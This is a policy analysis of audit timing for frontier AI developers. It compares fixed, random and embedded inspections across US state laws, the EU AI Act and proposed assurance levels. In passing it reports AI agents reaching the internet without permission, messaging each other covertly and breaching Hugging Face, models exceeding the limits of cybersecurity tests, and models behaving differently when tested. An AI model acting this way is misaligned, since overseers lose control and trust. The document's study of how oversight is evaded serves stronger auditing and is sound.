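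The fines, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, are small for companies of this size. The smallest company covered by the audit rule takes in about $1.4 million a day. In the deterrence model used earlier, a 50 percent chance of discovery and a $1 million fine would deter only violations worth less than $1 million to the company. Better timing cannot do much to deter violations worth more than that unless the company also fears how customers, investors or courts will react to the audit report.

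Two provisions of the Act could introduce timing rules without a new state law. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, so they could have to follow a professional standard on unannounced checks. A developer may also comply with the Act by following a federal rule that Illinois has designated as equivalent, if that rule requires audits at least as demanding. The federal rule could specify intervals or notice where Illinois did not.

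### Disclosure and verifiers in other states

The California and New York laws rely mainly on disclosure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists transparency reports, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports among the common obligations. A developer may therefore have to produce a document when it has a new model or an incident, but neither law requires a yearly visit to check that document.

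In Carnegie's November report, *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues defend California's approach as a way out of a dilemma. Rules written too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting for better evidence leaves society exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence by making companies disclose how they manage risks. The same argument applies to audit schedules, since an interval fixed by statute might soon be too long for a technology that changes this quickly. But a legislature can avoid that problem by setting a maximum interval and letting an agency shorten it.

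In September 2026, California added a law on verifiers. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must take steps by January 1, 2028, to select and regulate independent verification organizations, which assess the risks of AI models and systems. The agency must also convene working groups on standards and procedures. Each verifier must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. This report concerns the verifier's work and does not determine how often a developer faces an audit.

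An earlier version of SB 813 would have given developers a stronger reason to comply between audits. If a model injured someone while it was certified, its developer could have claimed a presumption of reasonable care in court, so even a week without certification could have been expensive. The incentive would still have depended on how often the certifier checked, because a certificate can remain valid after the developer's conduct has changed. The summary of the enacted law no longer includes this presumption.

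A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The registry comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. In Virginia, lawmakers have asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license verifiers and may consider a bill in early 2027.

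California's working groups could still recommend rules on the intervals between audits and the notice developers receive, but their recommendations will depend largely on what they think an audit is for. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier version of SB 813, a "covered audit" meant checking an AI system or model against state law or an advanced safety standard. Testing a model on one day reveals little about whether staff followed the security rules during the rest of the year.

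### Where EU officials can arrive unannounced

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models from the AI systems that companies build with them. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission supervises the models through its AI Office. The Office may evaluate a model when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

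For such an evaluation, the Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The request must give reasons and set a deadline for the company to provide access. The Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company beforehand. An evaluation is therefore a for-cause inspection with notice, and the Act sets no regular interval for evaluations.

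A different part of EU law covers unannounced inspections. The authorities that check products on the market can inspect companies on site without warning, and the AI Act lets them use this power remotely as well. The Act also allows unannounced inspections when companies test high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions. These powers apply to AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, rather than to the models those systems are built on.

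A frontier developer can still face unannounced inspections if it sells a system built on its own model, because the EU AI Act gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over such systems. Officials might arrive unannounced to examine a company's chatbot, but they would have to send a request with a deadline to evaluate the model behind it. A model still in training and not yet built into any product would be the hardest to inspect without warning.

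### Audits that companies have agreed to

The signatories of the White House accord have until December 31 to hire an external auditor, but this deadline does not determine how often the auditor will return or how much notice it will give. Unless the government adds requirements, each company can negotiate these terms in its contract with the auditor.

Earlier outside reviews were also negotiated projects, usually with a narrow subject. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes two. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, received limited, temporary access to the internal reasoning of two OpenAI models. METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect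 most of the sensitive evidence directly.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their audits. A company that chooses the date can wait until its safeguards are in order, so it can easily look safer than it usually is, even if nobody intends to deceive the auditor.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed evaluators, an arrangement closer to continuous presence. Evaluators who already have access to a file can read it without giving notice. But these promises are voluntary, and the companies may be able to narrow them later. Unless evaluators get a right to immediate access, like that of resident inspectors at nuclear plants, a company could close a system to them in the week they most need to examine it.

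### Surprise at the highest level of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At each higher level, the auditor has longer and more continuous access.

| Level | Length | Access | What the audit may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Testing of several model versions, some internal information | Any intentional concealment |
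| 2 | Months at least | Internal records, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs |
| 3 | Several years | All models, systems and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, several independent teams, short-notice and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

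The first level is the recommended minimum for frontier AI, and the second is the recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A three-week audit once a year would leave the auditor absent for 94 percent of the year. At the second level, auditors stay longer and check that the model they examine is the one the company has deployed.

The proposal's fourth level explicitly calls for surprise, through short-notice inspections of physical facilities, short-notice staff interviews and "regular unannounced inspections". Auditors at this level should detect violations before the violations can cause significant harm, which amounts to keeping detection time below the critical time. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's assurances.

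In January 2026, they considered the fourth level infeasible and the third at least very difficult, but thought that with enough investment the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027. The main obstacle is probably technical, since the fourth level relies on hardware that can prove what it has computed and on records that nobody can alter unnoticed. Money is probably a smaller obstacle. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. For the smallest company subject to the Illinois audit, $5 million is only 1 percent of revenue.

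Unannounced visits do not need this technology. They prevent slack as well as catch deception, which is a reason not to reserve them for the fourth level. A security team that postpones its access reviews after an audit may be busy rather than deceptive. Second-level auditors could look for such delays by arriving unannounced to check one control, provided the company had agreed in advance to let them in.

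"Regular" unannounced inspections could also defeat their purpose if evenly spaced. American nursing homes receive no notice of inspections, yet they still raise their effort as the usual date approaches.

A scheduled audit can keep some of the benefit of surprise by sampling logs at random, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for the highest levels. If the auditor picks ten past dates at random and asks for the access records from each, the company cannot change what happened on those days, though it may be able to falsify the records. The company would have to keep complete logs for the whole period, but the cost would be modest compared with repeated visits.

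Auditors can also test a model without the company knowing when. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that stop the developer from observing or influencing the tests, mainly so that it cannot prepare its models for them. Such tests resemble the silent inspections discussed earlier, which shorten the expected detection time. They work only if the auditor tests the system that customers use. A company can change a filter, a connected tool or the model that handles a request within hours, so a favorable result from a special test version may not apply to the product.

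### Matching audits to the pace of change

Brundage and colleagues suggest auditing different parts of a company at different intervals. They propose yearly or half-yearly assessments of slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture. Training runs, releases and serious incidents would trigger separate reviews, and automated systems would continuously monitor fast-changing features such as model behavior and software settings.

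An audit's conclusions would also expire when the facts behind them changed. Each certificate would list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and a material change to any of them would suspend or downgrade the certificate until the auditor had reviewed the change. This would keep people from relying on an outdated report until the next annual audit. But companies would be expected to flag upcoming changes themselves, and there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material. Unless automated monitoring covers the change, a developer could avoid a review by describing a major update as minor.

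Gomez and colleagues reach a similar division of labor for internal audit, in which auditors report to the company's board and may be employees, outside contractors or both. Most internal audit programs follow a board-approved schedule for the next 12 months. Auditors typically review high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months.

Gomez and colleagues consider yearly audits of AI developers suitable for governance and stable technical controls. Findings about models become outdated much sooner, because users discover new ways around safeguards and companies release new versions, so models may need half-yearly or quarterly audits. Continuous auditing suits access controls and logging, where software can collect the evidence. It reduces the work for the audited teams, but it takes specialist skills to build, concentrates sensitive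 data in one place and requires someone to check that the auditing software works.

Unexpected problems call for an ad hoc review, which can give limited assurance within six to eight weeks. That is faster than waiting for the next yearly audit, but if the critical time is two weeks, it is still too slow, and the company would need to contain the problem before the review was finished.

### Why some prefer planned reviews

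Gomez and colleagues value yearly audits partly because they are predictable, which gives a company steady oversight without overwhelming its staff. A formal audit can take several weeks of preparation, fieldwork and reporting. Often the engineers and safety staff who maintain the controls must also answer the auditors' questions. Too many audits can cause "assurance fatigue", and a short-notice review may burden a team already dealing with an incident.

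These are strong arguments against frequent, lengthy audits, but weaker ones against hiding the date of a brief check. An auditor who spends an hour examining who can open a server room disrupts little work, whether or not the staff expected her. Notice matters more when she needs to interview a particular engineer or reproduce an experiment that takes days to set up.

Confidentiality is another reason to plan ahead. Technical evidence such as model weights and system logs could do great harm if it leaked, so companies may want auditors to work in isolated rooms, with monitored sessions and limited access, which takes time to arrange for a new outside team. In-house auditors already work within the company's security system and could make surprise checks more easily, but others may doubt their independence. One compromise is to keep the most sensitive access with in-house auditors and bring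 in outside specialists for particular reviews.

Gomez and colleagues also discuss third-party compliance reviews, in which outsiders check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Policies and organization charts can show that a rule exists, but to establish that staff follow it, reviewers also need interviews, incident records or a chance to watch procedures in operation. Reviewers therefore have reason to ask about ordinary weeks as well as the week of the visit.

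A drawback of publishing an audit plan is that each team learns when to expect scrutiny and when not to. A team that manages a low-risk area may go three years between reviews and know that it won't be reviewed this year. The board could reduce this certainty by publishing the general program but reserving a few audits for areas and dates chosen at random.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves such choices largely to the companies. According to Gomez and colleagues, a signatory must assign responsibility for assessing how well it manages systemic risks and report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company may use its own staff or an outside firm for the work.

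### Intervals, notice and triggers compared

| Arrangement | Interval | Notice | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly from 2028 | No rule | Calendar |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No yearly third-party audit | No audit visit to announce | New models and incidents can trigger company reports |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None in the published summaries | None in the published summaries | Standards still to come |
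| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | None fixed | Request with a deadline for access | Insufficient information or concern about systemic risk |
| EU AI Act, AI systems | None fixed | Can be unannounced | Market surveillance or real-world testing |
| White House accord | Not settled by the hiring deadline | Not settled by the hiring deadline | Voluntary commitment |
| Embedded evaluators | Continuing access | Depends on the terms of access | Voluntary commitment |
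| Assurance levels 1 and 2 | Separate audits lasting weeks or months | No general rule | Calendar, releases or incidents |
| Assurance level 3 | Continuous over several years | Ongoing access | Continuous monitoring and major decisions |
| Assurance level 4 | Continuous | Short or none for inspections | Continuous verification |
| Internal audit | From every three years to continuous, depending on risk | Usually planned, short for ad hoc reviews | Audit plan, incidents or major changes |

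## Which rhythm of visits would suit frontier AI developers

When an auditor should check something at a frontier AI developer depends on how fast it changes and whether the changes leave a record. A signed decision to release a model will be the same in six months, but the list of people who can access the model's weights may be different tomorrow.

### What changes overnight and what leaves a record

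Audit findings about governance stay current longest, as Gomez and colleagues point out, but an auditor may learn little from them about daily practice. Before hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, the company had documented its risks and its rules for handling incidents, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

The table sorts the things an auditor examines by how fast they change and what record they leave. A spot check is a short unannounced inspection of one or two controls. The last column is an inference from the earlier results on traces and advance notice, though Brundage and colleagues also recommend periodic reviews of governance and event-triggered reviews of training runs.

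| What the auditor checks | How fast it can change | What record it leaves | Suggested timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions, such as approving a release | Over months | Minutes and signed approvals | Scheduled yearly review |
| Training runs | Over days or weeks | Computing records, saved versions of the model | Review when a large run starts and ends |
| Internal deployment | Daily | Usage logs, if the company keeps them | Continuous monitoring and spot checks |
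| Security controls | Within hours | A history of settings, if the company keeps one | Spot checks |
| Incident reports | With each incident | Internal logs and messages to compare with the report | Scheduled review of a random sample |

Brundage and colleagues class a company's security posture as slow-moving and suggest assessing it once or twice a year. That schedule suits the design of a security system, which takes months to change, but not individual settings, which staff can change in minutes.

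Tamper-proof records reduce the need for surprise inspections, because a company preparing for a scheduled visit cannot alter the record of what it did earlier. Training runs are a promising case, since auditors could track how a company uses its computing power and look for large runs it has not disclosed. Brundage and colleagues warn that this is technically hard, so less demanding audits will probably have to rely on the company's own account of how it uses its computing power.

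Unannounced visits matter most for conditions that staff can correct overnight. An engineer might give her whole team access to an unreleased model to save time, intend to withdraw it later, and do so only when she hears that auditors are coming on Monday. The auditors would then find the company following its rules, and without good logs they could not tell that it had broken them the week before.

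### How fast events move

OpenAI released new models on March 5, April 23, July 9 and September 3, 2026, at intervals of 49, 77 and 56 days. At that pace, a year between audits spans about six releases. An audit that ended on a random day between March 5 and September 3 would have described OpenAI's newest model for about a month, on average, before the next release. Gomez and colleagues cite an older figure of one major release every 110 days. Four releases by one company are a small sample, but at either pace, a yearly report on a model's behavior would be out of date for most of the year.

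Incidents unfold even faster. From July 11 to 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on July 20, a week after it ended.

According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, the trouble had begun about two months before the attack, when models in training found a way to reach the internet without permission. As early as May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents meant to work separately were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but did not understand how serious this was. Detection therefore took nine days counting from the attack, or more than two months counting from the first unauthorized access. An auditor had almost no chance of being on site that weekend, but might have found the weakness in the training environment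 in the two months before.

The same account shows how easily evidence can disappear, even if nobody intends it. The agents' activity crashed the service they had compromised, and OpenAI's rebuild of the service erased the message board. A company that relies on records instead of surprise inspections should therefore copy its logs somewhere ordinary repairs won't erase them, and an auditor should check that it does.

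Reporting an incident to the authorities can take longer than the incident itself. A report of a June incident involving access to a Medicare portal reached the U.S. government only in September. That three-month delay is as long as the interval between quarterly audits. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California needs to ensure companies tell the government enough about serious incidents. An auditor can help by comparing the date staff first recorded an incident with the date the company reported it.

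An auditor may face too many incidents to examine each one. California is suing OpenAI, and its attorney general describes the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet, but the figure gives a sense of scale. If a company had reported four of 80 incidents late, an auditor who checked 20 at random would have a 69 percent chance of finding at least one of the four.

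### Four visits a year under two plans

Suppose an auditor can make four visits a year. One plan puts all four on fixed quarterly dates. The other has one fixed visit and an average of three random ones, with the same chance of a random visit every day. The table applies the detection formula derived earlier to acts that begin just after a fixed visit and leave no trace. Suppose also that an auditor who is present during such an act always finds it.

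| Length of the act | Four fixed visits | One fixed visit, three random on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0% | 2% |
| 14 days | 0% | 11% |
| 30 days | 0% | 22% |
| 60 days | 0% | 39% |
| 90 days | 0% | 52% |
| 200 days | 100% | 81% |
| 400 days | 100% | 100% |

For example, a team might use an unreleased model for 30 days without the required monitoring. Fixed quarterly visits offer no protection against this if the team knows the dates. The mixed plan has a 22 percent chance of detecting it, which is enough to deter the team in the deterrence model used earlier if the penalty exceeds about 3.6 times the gain. However, the mixed plan is less reliable against long acts. If a security team stays understaffed for 200 days, a quarterly visit is certain to fall within that period, but the mixed plan has a 19 percent chance of missing it.

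As with two visits a year, fixed dates work better if nobody times the weakness around the audits. A 60-day weakness that starts on a random date has a 66 percent chance of overlapping a quarterly visit and a 49 percent chance of overlapping a visit under the mixed plan. The weakness in OpenAI's training environment was probably of this kind, since there is no sign that anyone timed it around an audit.

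Neither plan works for an act that lasts three days. Even 84 random visits a year would give only a 50% chance of catching one. Acts this short need continuous monitoring, with software that detects warning signs such as unexpected internet connections and alerts someone who can stop the system.

Logs kept for 90 days would still show such an event at the next quarterly visit, but the auditor must also look at the right days. An auditor who reads the logs of ten random days from a 91-day quarter has only a 30 percent chance of including any of the event's three days. Software should therefore search the whole period, and auditors should use random samples to check that the software works.

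### Yearly reviews and reviews tied to events

A scheduled yearly review is suited to examining safety decisions, responsibilities within the company and the quality of its written rules. It lets auditors arrange interviews with the people who made the decisions. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, considers such interviews more important than documents. He says in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as an auditor with none.

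Auditors may need to update the scope of the yearly review more than once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite professional guidance that auditors should reassess risks at least quarterly in a fast-changing organization. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the attack. Auditors who wrote their plan that summer would have underestimated the risk of attacks carried out mostly by AI.

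Reviews triggered by releases keep up better with the models. But the company chooses the release date, so it can prepare for the review, and it has commercial reasons to keep the review short. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records a case in which the longest continuous access for any outside evaluator before a release was between two and three weeks. Even at three weeks each, six reviews a year would take 18 weeks.

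Waiting for a release to trigger a review is also too late for some risks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Employees saw kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access to the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also did so from inside OpenAI's systems, not through a product. These cases suggest that a review should begin when a large training run starts or when employees first use a new model, with another review before release.

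If a review begins only when a training run exceeds a set amount of computing power, a company could avoid it by splitting the run into several smaller ones. Adding up the computing power behind each model, including earlier runs that it builds on, would make this harder. Inspectors could then spot-check computing records for runs that the company had left out of the total.

Tests before release also have a more basic limit. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results apply outside the test settings. A review tied to a release should therefore lead to closer monitoring in the weeks afterward, when employees and customers use the model in ways nobody tested.

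### Random spot checks

A spot check could take an hour or a day. An auditor might arrive without notice, ask for the current list of people who can open a model's weights, and compare it with the list of people whose work requires that access. She could also check whether logging is on, or trigger a harmless test alarm and time the staff's response. The test alarm has some precedent. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that METR recently helped the company stress-test its monitoring.

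Spot checks depend on immediate access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. This recommendation could naturally extend to unexplained delays, since a company can correct an access list in a few hours.

Some AI models behave differently when they recognize a test, so auditors may also need to sample ordinary use in ways the model cannot detect. Experts disagree about how much this would reveal.

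Spot checks cannot replace longer reviews. An auditor who checks an access list learns whether it is correct that day, but not whether the company's leaders would delay a profitable release over a safety concern. She also cannot evaluate a new model in an afternoon.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Embedded evaluators could make surprise checks without first having to get into the building. According to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised evaluators desks, access badges and the right to publish key findings, including what access they did not receive. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic has since named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator.

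OpenAI's first agreements look more like long scheduled inspections. The company announced them in November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the measures meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review the company's own tests of how its models behave. Six weeks is about 12 percent of a year, and employees will know when the evaluators leave. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the first stay with about eight more weeks in early 2027, according to thezvi.

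The terms also make unannounced checks difficult. OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo may speak with, and Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.) If other employees approach Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the evaluators can read Slack, where employees discuss their work. Any request for something outside the agreed list gives the company notice.

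OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. The agreements may well produce useful research on the models. But as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is where unannounced visits would help most.

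Surprise checks would require the immediate access that resident inspectors have at nuclear plants. Evaluators could test whether they have it in practice by recording how long they wait for access after each request. If the wait is usually two days, the company can fix any problem that takes less than two days. Evaluators could publish the typical delay without revealing secrets. This is a suggestion based on the definition of notice, but it fits Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which lets Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

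Evaluators who stay for years may lose their independence. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that desks and badges were "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An evaluator who has lunch with the security team every day may not want to embarrass it with a surprise check. Someone outside the company could draw the dates and subjects at random and send them to the evaluator on the morning of the check, so that she would not choose whom to surprise and staff could not learn her habits.

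That outsider should also have no other business with the company. According to Tom's Guide, Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

### A combined timetable

The following timetable is inferred from the calculations and evidence above, and nobody has tested it on an AI company. A scheduled review once a year would cover governance, safety decisions and a sample of incident reports. Shorter reviews would start when a company begins a large training run, first uses a new model internally or makes a major release. Inspectors would also spot-check security controls and internal use on random dates, an average of three times a year. Software would monitor fast-moving activity continuously, and embedded evaluators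 would see its alerts at the same time as the company.

Sharing the alerts matters because OpenAI's staff saw the agents' messages in May and missed their significance. An outsider might have asked more questions, though this is far from certain. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside researchers who investigated the breach, admitted afterward that the field lacks good ways to oversee many AI agents working together, Mother Jones reports.

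Three spot checks a year is only a rough estimate of the best number. Six a year would raise the chance of catching an act that lasts 30 days from 22 to 39 percent. A regulator might start with three and add more if staff often fail them. The company should know the average number of checks per year but not how many remain in the current year, because a fixed quota would create a safe period once it was used up.

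### Scarce auditors, security and disruption

Few people are qualified to audit a frontier AI developer. Chiodo argues that the audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had only six days on site in total, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

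Spot checks would use little of this scarce time. Suppose a yearly review takes six people six weeks, or 36 person-weeks. Three spot checks by two people for two days each would add 2.4 person-weeks, or about 7 percent. Many of the checks would also need only ordinary security auditors, who are more numerous than experts on AI models. Scarcity is a stronger argument against reviewing every release. If four people spent three weeks reviewing each of six releases a year, that would take 72 person-weeks, twice as much as the yearly review, so auditors should probably save full reviews for models that are much more capable than the last.

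Outside testing can be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had identified incidents in which models acted beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests. The partners' test setups and the models' growing abilities both contributed to the incidents. This is a good reason not to run such tests at short notice, but it hardly applies to an auditor who reads an access list on a company computer, because she needn't run a model or take any data away.

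Unannounced visits create a security problem that scheduled visits mostly avoid. A stranger who arrives without warning and demands immediate access to sensitive systems behaves as a spy might. The company should vet a pool of auditors in advance and have a way to confirm within minutes that a visitor is one of them. Embedded evaluators reduce the problem further because the guards already know them.

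How much an audit disrupts a developer depends mainly on what work it interrupts. Gomez and colleagues find that reviews of models cause the most friction because they can hold up a release, while reviews of the surrounding systems usually don't. Auditors can therefore limit unannounced inspections largely to checks that don't delay a release. During a serious incident, an auditor could start with the logs and leave the engineers alone until they have contained it.

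Several auditors may still get in each other's way. A six-week yearly review and six three-week release reviews would fill 46 percent of the year if they never overlapped, so nearly half of random spot checks would happen while another team was on site. A team testing a model may never look at the access lists, so those weeks still need spot checks, which the team already on site could make. At other times, keeping the chance of a quick return low but above zero, as described earlier, would prevent most overlapping visits.

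The evidence on gaming comes from nursing homes, restaurants and other industries that have little in common with AI. The figures in the four-visit comparison do not depend on that evidence, because they follow from how long an act lasts and when the visits happen. But nobody knows whether employees at AI companies would relax after a scheduled audit. If they would not, the mixed plan would be worse than quarterly visits at finding accidental flaws, with little benefit to make up for it.

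Access logs from several scheduled reviews would help answer which rhythm suits a developer. If staff permissions stay the same throughout, the auditor could move some random visits back to fixed dates. If permissions fall sharply in the week before each review, more visits should come without warning.
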